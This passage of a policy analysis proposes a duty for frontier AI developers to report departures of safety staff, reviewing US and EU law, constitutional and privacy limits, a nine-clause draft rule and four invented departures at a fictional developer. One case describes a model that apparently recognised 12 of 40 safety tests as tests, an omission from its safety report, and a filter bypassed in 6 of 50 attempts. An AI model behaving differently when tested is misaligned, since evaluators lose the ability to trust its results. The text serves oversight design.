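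## Finding legal authority for the duty

A regulator would need legal authority to collect those staffing figures or demand an exit filing. AI laws already require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so the drafter can start by looking for a place in them to add a duty to disclose departures.

### What AI law requires now

California's SB 53 covers developers that have used at least 10^26 calculations to train a model and places stricter duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As Kodama and Chen explain, each of these larger developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must follow that framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Every three months, it also sends California a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

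New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident.

The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 calculations. Its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies by other means.

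None of these laws treats a departure as an incident. If a researcher left with stolen model weights, SB 53 would require an incident report only if the theft led to death or injury. It would not require one if a researcher left because a manager had dropped a failed test.

The rules on internal governance come closer to supporting an exit-disclosure duty. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe the governance practices that put the framework into effect. The EU Code asks signatories to define who is responsible for managing serious risks at each level of the company, and to give those people enough resources. Signatories must also reassess their framework if they have reason to think something has materially undermined it. Losing most of a testing team might qualify, but one person's exit rarely would, and the company makes that judgment.

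SB 53 offers another route because it makes a developer's own framework binding. A company could promise in its framework to notify California within five business days whenever its head of testing leaves, and the state could fine it for breaking that promise. The company could later delete the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating AI through published safety frameworks, so the same route may become available elsewhere.

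### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |
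| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Audits and reports, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |

Their comparison mentions no duty to report departures in any of the three, though a short summary could leave one out. The July version of the first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has several provisions that touch on staff:

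- A large developer must register with the Commerce Department, name three contact people and renew the registration by the date of any material change. If the head of safety is one of the three, their exit forces an update. The company could avoid this by naming three lawyers.
- A yearly outside audit must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior people who carry out its framework. An auditor might notice that a safety post had been empty for ten months, but possibly long after the vacancy began.
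- Auditors and evaluators can demand access to "personnel". A tester who left last week may no longer count.
- The regulator can add questions to the incident report. It could ask whether anyone responsible for the failed safeguard had recently left, but only after something had gone wrong.

The best legal basis for an exit duty is the bill's rulemaking power. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must cover internal governance. The department could require every framework to include a promise to report departures from named posts. A developer might object in court that Congress had said nothing about departures, and since 2024 federal judges have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress could prevent that dispute by mentioning changes of responsible staff in the bill.

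The penalty also depends on which part of the bill the duty is added to. In the July version, the penalty for an outdated registration is $10,000 a day, so a notice 30 days late would cost $300,000. A company protecting a launch worth $20 million could easily afford that. Breaching the bill's other reporting duties can cost up to $1 million a day, or up to $30 million over the same period.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal AI testing office, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". If a departure took a company below the required level, CAISI would have good reason to want to know about it. Evaluators inside the company would probably hear about the departure anyway, and could speak to the departing employee before they lost access to their records. Schiff had also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI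 Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

Federal law could also have stopped states from creating their own exit duty. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of FRONTIER, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that this provision made an otherwise good bill do more harm than good. The July FRONTIER Act also aimed for uniform national standards on transparency, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,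 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress. Of the three current versions, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and it has one Republican backer.

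The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor could require exit notices in its contract with a developer, without new legislation.

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Once its registration takes effect, it will have to report certain departures on Form 8-K, as other public companies do. But Item 5.02, the part of the form that deals with departures, covers only people near the top of the company. Below the chief executive and finance chief, it broadly covers the three highest-paid other executive officers. Executive officers are those who run a main part of the business or make policy for the whole company.

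At Anthropic, the rule would cover chief executive Dario Amodei and every director. It would probably not cover Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research, and would not have covered Mrinank Sharma when he led the Safeguards Research team. Even a chief safety officer with real power over releases could fall outside it if other executives earned more. Fortune reported that a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. The trustees are not directors, so a trustee could resign over safety without triggering Item 5.02.

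A company going public must also identify "significant employees" who are not executives, and the SEC's rule gives research scientists as an example. Anthropic might have to name some senior safety researchers under this rule. But the disclosure only covers who works there when the company offers shares to new investors, and the company does not have to file a notice when a named employee later leaves.

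Securities law also prohibits misleading investors. If a company stated in its prospectus that 40 people tested every model when 30 of them had already resigned, investors might have a claim. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over risk warnings that described security problems as a possibility when Google had already found one. But the Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence violates the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A company can therefore avoid much of the legal risk by saying little about its safety team.

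The SEC could require companies to report safety staff departures on Form 8-K, but it would have to justify the change mainly as investor protection. The rule would not cover developers that stayed private. Alphabet and Meta are already listed, but their AI safety staff are even further from the top of the company than Anthropic's. Form 8-K is also public, so it could be used only for the public part of a split filing.

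### The objection to compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Courts apply different tests to different kinds of required statements, so whether an exit form survives a lawsuit could depend on how its questions are worded.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to mention this. Under the ruling, a government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not burden the business too much.

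In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that test to a California law on pregnancy centres. The law required licensed centres, including ones that opposed abortion, to tell patients about free or low-cost abortions available through the state. The Court reasoned that the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and that abortion was a controversial topic.

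The reports at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) were closer to an exit filing. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the state would publish the reports. The federal appeals court for California and eight other western states found that the requirement probably compelled companies to express opinions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way, and sided with X.

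Suppose a developer's exit form asks for the date its head of testing left, the name of her successor and the date of her last written objection. These are facts in the company's own records. Asking why she "really" left would require the company to guess at another person's motives. Asking whether her warning was justified would make it take a side in the public argument about AI risk, which looks much more like *X Corp.*

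A company could still challenge a factual form. *Zauderer* was about advertising, so the company could argue that the lenient test does not apply to exit filings. The state would answer that businesses routinely send regulators factual reports, such as records of workplace injuries. It could add that it was collecting evidence about a hazard rather than spreading a message.

Confidentiality helps because the company does not have to publish statements it disagrees with, and the state can show that it chose a less intrusive method than publication. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court objected to making companies report on possible harm to children, even though only the government would have received the reports, because it thought the law required companies to give opinions about their own products. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities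 confidentially disclose their major donors. The state collected far more names than it used and had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. An AI regulator would need to show that it reads the filings and can keep them secret.

These cases suggest narrowing what the company must say in response to a leaver's concerns. Requiring it to accept or dispute each claim, and explain its view, comes close to demanding an opinion. It would be safer to ask which tests the company ran, when it ran them and what it changed afterwards. The company could still add its opinion.

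The departing person has a stronger objection than the company, because requiring her to declare that she knew of no serious risk would compel an individual to vouch for her former employer. Letting her answer "I prefer not to say" removes most of the problem. The rule should also state that the factual questions remain in force if a court strikes down the others. In *X Corp.*, the appeals court had to send the case back for the lower court to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without the offending part.

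### Employee privacy

An exit filing contains personal data about the leaver, and often about the manager she disagreed with. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for handling it. A disclosure duty would supply that basis only if it came from EU law or the law of a member state. A Californian developer reporting on an employee in Dublin under California law would therefore need another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the employee's privacy. The developer would also have to satisfy the GDPR's rules on sending personal data outside Europe.

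The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Suppose the Dublin employee resigns because of cancer. A form with questions about unresolved hazards, rather than her reason for leaving, would avoid collecting health data, which has extra protection and would give the regulator no information about the models. Accusations of crime, such as theft of model weights, also have special rules, which is another reason to keep them in a separate section.

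Under the GDPR, people generally have a right to see data about themselves. A manager accused of removing a test result could ask the regulator for the statement that named him, which might expose the leaver. EU and national law allow limits on access to protect investigations and whistleblowers, but an exit law should state those limits clearly. Otherwise, a cautious developer might leave out information the regulator needed, because breaking the GDPR's main rules can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

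The United States has no comparable federal law on employee data. California's privacy law covers employees but makes exceptions for information a company must report by law, which is another reason for the exit duty to state exactly what the company must send.

### Which instrument to use

| Instrument | Speed | Reach | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Often a year or more | Every developer the law covers | Fines and court orders |
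| Agency rule | Months, if the agency already has the power | Limited by the statute behind it | Penalties in that statute |
| Licence condition | Needs a licensing law first | Every developer that wants to release a model | Refusal or delay of a release |
| Procurement condition | Fairly fast for new contracts | Companies that sell to the government | Loss of contracts |
| Voluntary commitment | Days | Companies that agree | Reputation, or SB 53 fines if it is in the framework |

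Even if a federal bill passed, it would take time to affect departures. If Congress passed the July version of FRONTIER on 1 March 2027, the rules on frameworks would be due by 28 August 2027 and most companies' frameworks by 1 March 2028. If the SAFE AI Act passed on the same day, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in September 2028. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028.

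A licence condition has the strongest penalty, since a company that failed to file could not release its model. But a regulator would hesitate to hold up a major product over a late form, and the company would know that. A more sensible rule would delay a release only when the missing filing concerned someone who had tested that model.

The government could make exit notices a condition of its contracts with AI developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, warns that a requirement to assess models before the government buys them would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. Checking whether an exit notice has arrived takes far less expertise. However, a developer could avoid the condition by giving up government contracts. The First Amendment also limits what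 speech the government can require through contracts. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups fighting AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for federal money.

Companies could make voluntary commitments immediately, but those with the most to hide have the least reason to do so. Shareholders may not be able to force them. According to Fortune, a single share controlled by Anthropic's founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except electing most of the board, so the founders could defeat a shareholder proposal for exit notices on their own.

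In Europe, the AI Office could begin without a new law by using its existing power to demand information. It could ask each developer to name the people in posts responsible for serious risks, then ask for an update when one of them leaves. It would have to explain why it needed the information, and it might still learn of a departure from the news.

A short statute is the best permanent basis for the duty. It should set out the duty to file, the covered roles, the deadline, the penalties and the rules on secrecy, because companies are most likely to challenge these parts. An agency could then write the detailed questions and update them as the work changes. Until one passes, a promise in a company's SB 53 framework is the quickest way to create a duty that a state can enforce.

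## A draft rule applied to four departures

The draft rule below covers the main parts of the duty in nine clauses. It is an illustration that no legislature or regulator has proposed, and its numbers are judgment calls.

1. Covered roles. Each developer registers the people responsible for testing dangerous abilities, running safeguards, leading alignment research and approving safety reports. Anyone else who can sign off a risk assessment, delay a release or decide which tests a model must pass also holds a covered role, whatever their title or contract.
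2. Triggers. The developer files when someone in a covered role resigns, loses the job, moves to other work or reaches the end of a contract. It also files when the person loses the power to decide alone for more than 30 days, or is away for more than 30 days in a year without medical or parental leave. Closing or merging a safety team is a trigger too. If the person leaves the company within 12 months of giving up the role, the developer files again.
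3. Public notice. The regulator publishes the role, the date, the team's size before and after, and the successor's name, but no reason.
4. Company's account. The developer confidentially states which trigger applied, lists the person's written concerns and objections from the past 12 months, says which it has resolved, and names any test that has stopped. After a dismissal, it also quotes the policy, dates the conduct and the investigation, and names who decided. A senior officer signs.
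5. Protected statement. The departing person returns a separate form to the regulator, on which "I prefer not to say" is always an acceptable answer. Contract terms that limit the statement are void. The regulator presumes retaliation if a dismissal comes within 90 days after a written objection to a release, or if the person's shares get worse treatment within two years after the statement. The developer can rebut this with evidence.
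6. Company response. The developer answers each concern that the regulator passes on by saying which tests it ran, when, and what it changed.
7. Follow-up. The regulator interviews everyone who lost the job, reported a hazard, contradicted the company or left within 30 days before a major release, and a random fifth of the rest. It also inspects after some ordinary exits, so that an inspection does not expose whoever reported a hazard.
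8. Penalties. A developer pays up to $50,000 for each day a filing is late and up to $50 million for a knowingly false one. An individual pays up to $10,000, and only for a knowing falsehood.
9. Review. The regulator collects staffing figures for a year before the duty begins and publishes a review after two years of filings. The rule lapses after the third year unless the legislature renews it.

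The form should offer a fixed list of verbs for clause 4. Cooley advises companies that change auditors to write "resigned" or "dismissed" and to avoid "parted ways", which could mean either.

New York may be able to adopt part of this without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's law does not give its agency such broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York office can also charge large developers for its running costs.

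However, New York's fines stop at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, too little to deter a lie that protects a valuable launch. The Act's exemption from public-records law lists only incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, so exit statements might not stay secret. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's yearly incident report must not compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, but New York's equivalent provision does not mention employees. New York could therefore start with the public notice and leave the confidential clauses to its legislature.

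### The timetable

The clock starts with notice, the end of work in the role or the loss of system access, whichever comes first.

| Deadline | If the trigger is Monday 6 March 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 6 March | The developer preserves the person's records |
| 1 business day | 7 March | It tells the regulator who has left the role and when the next release is due, and gives the person the form |
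| 5 business days | 13 March | It files the public notice |
| 15 business days | 27 March | Both sides send sealed accounts |
| 20 business days | 3 April | The regulator acknowledges the statement and shares what it can with each side |
| 30 business days | 17 April | Both sides reply |
| 40 business days | 1 May | The regulator finishes its first interviews |
| 3 months after the statement | 27 June | It tells the person what it has done |
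| 1 year after the statement | 27 March 2029 | The person's chance to correct an answer without penalty ends |

In an emergency, the departing person can send the statement on the first day, and the regulator must phone within one business day.

### Four invented departures

Corvane is the fictional developer whose head of biological-risk testing resigned over a dropped test. In each case below, a different Corvane employee leaves a covered role on 6 March 2028, seven weeks before a major release on 24 April.

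**A quiet reassignment.** Karin Holt, who runs tests for cyberattack abilities, becomes a product manager in Corvane's healthcare business, a move similar to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's at OpenAI. The public notice states that her position is vacant and that the team has shrunk from nine people to eight, but names no successor. In its confidential account, Corvane reports no written concerns but says two tests have stopped. Holt writes that she knows of no unresolved hazard and wanted to build products again.

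Nobody has made an accusation, but the regulator now knows that two tests may not take place before the April release and can ask who will run them. Holt's statement deserves some caution because she still works for Corvane and depends on the company for her next promotion.

Corvane could avoid the filing by leaving Holt's name on the register while she spends four days a week on healthcare. The regulator could best check for this by comparing the register with the signatures on recent safety reports. If someone else has signed the last two, the regulator should ask Corvane why.

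**A contested dismissal.** Dev Mistry approves safety reports and deals with outside evaluators. Corvane dismisses him for sharing confidential information. He says that sharing it was his job, as Tomek Korbak said after OpenAI dismissed him. The public learns only that someone else now holds the post.

In its sealed account, Corvane says that Mistry sent restricted material to an evaluator on 9 and 16 February, and quotes a policy dated 22 February. Corvane opened its investigation on 28 February. Mistry adds in his account that on 23 February he had objected in writing to the April release. The regulator can see that the policy is newer than the messages and that the investigation began five days after the objection. It presumes retaliation, and Corvane has until 17 April to produce evidence to the contrary.

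Corvane then sends an older policy that let staff share test results but not details of a model's design. The message of 16 February included a design detail, so Mistry probably broke a rule. But the records show that two colleagues who made the same mistake received only a warning. Corvane would have to explain the difference, and an employment investigator might still be unable to tell whether Corvane would have dismissed him without the objection.

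This comparison would be impossible if Mistry were the only person who dealt with evaluators, so a company could still use a broad confidentiality rule to remove someone in a post like his.

**A public resignation over risk.** Lucy Farrow, who leads alignment research at Corvane, resigns and posts online that AI companies are racing to build something nobody can control. Corvane's public notice a week later adds only the size of her team and her successor's name.

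On the confidential form, Farrow writes that she left over the general direction of AI. She also reports that the new model appeared to recognise 12 of 40 safety tests as tests, and that the draft safety report does not mention this. Corvane lists no written concern, because she had raised the matter only in meetings. Her account of the tests is much easier to investigate than her post, because the regulator can demand the records of all 40 and ask whether the model behaved differently in the 12.

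Farrow might not bother to fill in the form properly after saying so much in public, and "I prefer not to say" would be a lawful answer. Corvane's list would also stay empty if managers discouraged written objections and she never used a log of spoken concerns.

The confidential form must not become a reason to discourage public resignations. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Jacob Coxon's post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. A sealed statement read only by officials could not have had that effect.

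**A friendly move to a competitor.** Paul Teague, who runs Corvane's safeguards, accepts a better offer from a rival. This may be the most common kind of exit. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that, of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

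In January a tester got past Corvane's filter against cyberattack instructions in 6 of 50 attempts. Teague's team changed the filter on 14 February, but nobody repeated the test. Corvane lists the concern as resolved. Teague believes it is, so he writes that he knows of no serious risk the company has failed to deal with. The regulator therefore receives two accounts that agree, and the public learns only that Corvane has a new head of safeguards.

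Unless Teague is in the random fifth chosen for interview, the regulator will probably never learn that the fix is untested. The drafter could close this gap by requiring a retest date for every concern that a company calls resolved. A dishonest version would be harder to catch, since Corvane and Teague could agree on a false date, and neither would have much reason to tell the regulator.

### Two simpler versions

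A legislature might prefer a public notice alone, which would need no secure database and few investigators. It could instead require a confidential interview with everyone who leaves a covered role, after the company privately tells the regulator about the exit.

| Departure | Full draft | Public notice alone | Confidential interview alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt's reassignment | The vacancy and two stopped tests | The vacancy | The stopped tests, if the interviewer asks |
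| Mistry's dismissal | Both accounts, with dates and records | A change of post-holder | Mistry's account, with nothing from Corvane to check it against |
| Farrow's resignation | The claim about 12 tests, and the power to demand the records | Almost nothing beyond her post | The claim, but no duty on Corvane to answer |
| Teague's move | Probably nothing about the untested fix | A change of post-holder | A fair chance of finding the untested fix |

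The public notice works best for Holt, because journalists and investors could ask about the vacancy without waiting for the regulator. It works worst for Mistry, because outsiders would not know that Corvane had dismissed him.

In Teague's case, the interview alone works better than the full draft, because the regulator would be certain to talk to him instead of having a one-in-five chance of doing so. A skilled interviewer would ask how he knew the filter worked. This is a good reason to change clause 7 so that the regulator interviews everyone for the first two years. The regulator could return to sampling if it found nothing in interviews after friendly exits.

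### How much work it would take

The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. Suppose each has 40 covered roles and 20% of the people in them leave or move each year:

5 developers × 40 roles × 20% = 40 filings a year

Suppose an ordinary filing takes the company 12 hours and the regulator 8, while a disputed one takes 50 and 30. If a fifth of filings are disputed, the average filing takes 32 hours, and 40 filings a year take 1,280. The five companies would do 784 of those hours, about 157 each, and the regulator would do 496.

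| Yearly turnover | Filings | Total hours if 10% are disputed | Total hours if 20% are disputed | Total hours if 40% are disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 520 | 640 | 880 |
| 20% | 40 | 1,040 | 1,280 | 1,760 |
| 30% | 60 | 1,560 | 1,920 | 2,640 |

A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so even the highest figure is about one and a half full-time jobs across five companies and a regulator. Interviewing everyone would add about 26 interviews to the middle case. At six hours each, including preparation, that is 156 hours, or 12% more.

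The time assumptions look reasonable compared with existing forms. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2024) puts the average Form 8-K at about 8.4 hours. An exit filing should take longer because someone has to search for written concerns, and the departing person's time is additional. OMB.report's *Tips, Complaints and Referral Database-TCR* lists 17,500 hours for 35,000 responses to the SEC's tip form, or half an hour each. Two hours for each exit statement would add 80 hours a year.

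Turnover is harder to estimate. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of a group of Anthropic employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, yearly turnover is about 11% at Anthropic and 20% at Meta. These figures cover all kinds of staff and exclude internal moves, which can be numerous. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote its original AlphaFold paper, on predicting protein shapes, within about a year.

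Growth could matter more than turnover. By Zeki's figures, OpenAI's research and engineering staff has been growing by roughly 97% a year, so 40 covered roles could soon become 80.

The table also leaves out investigations. If four filings a year revealed a serious hazard and each took 500 hours to investigate, the investigations would take 2,000 hours a year, more than processing all the filings. A legislature that funded only the processing would leave the regulator unable to check the warnings it received.

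### Judging the rule after two years

At 40 a year, the review would have about 80 filings to examine. The warning levels below are starting points, and the regulator should publish its own before the first filing arrives, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

| Measure | What to count | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Late filings | Filings that miss a deadline, and exits found only through the yearly list of role-holders | More than 8 |
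| Repeated wording | Factual answers copied almost word for word from the company's earlier filings | More than half |
| Disagreements between accounts | Exits where the two sides differ on a date, test or event | Fewer than 4, or more than 40 |
| Follow-ups opened | Interviews, demands for documents and inspections | Any hazard report without one |
| Hazards confirmed | Hazards new to the regulator that records or a repeated test support | None |
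| Safety staffing | People in covered roles as a share of research staff, and length of vacancies | A fall of more than a fifth in the share, or vacancies twice as long |

Safety staffing has to be measured as a share of research staff because the companies are growing fast. If a developer doubled its research staff and hired only 20% more safety staff, the number of safety staff would rise but their share would fall by 40%.

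Few disagreements could mean good relations or answers agreed in advance, and the interviews should help tell these apart. The regulator should also track reports from current staff, using the California Attorney General's yearly totals as a baseline. If these reports fell sharply after the exit rule began, it might mean that staff were saving their warnings for the form.

Confirmed hazards are the most important measure and the easiest to misread. If the regulator confirmed none in 80 exits, the true rate could still be nearly 4%, or about three hazards in two years. A count of zero could even be a success if companies had started fixing problems before people left. In that case, the companies' internal logs should show that they resolved concerns faster than in the baseline year.

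The legislature should repeal the confidential clauses if two years of filings and interviews have led to no confirmed hazard, restarted test or corrected safety report, and the logs show no faster handling of concerns. The public notice could stay, because it imposes little burden and gives outsiders a record of who is responsible for safety.

If the share of safety staff had also fallen by more than a fifth at three or more of the five developers, with no better explanation than the rule, the legislature should repeal the public notice too. A serious leak of statements would justify suspending the confidential clauses without waiting for the review, since it would harm the people who had trusted the regulator.
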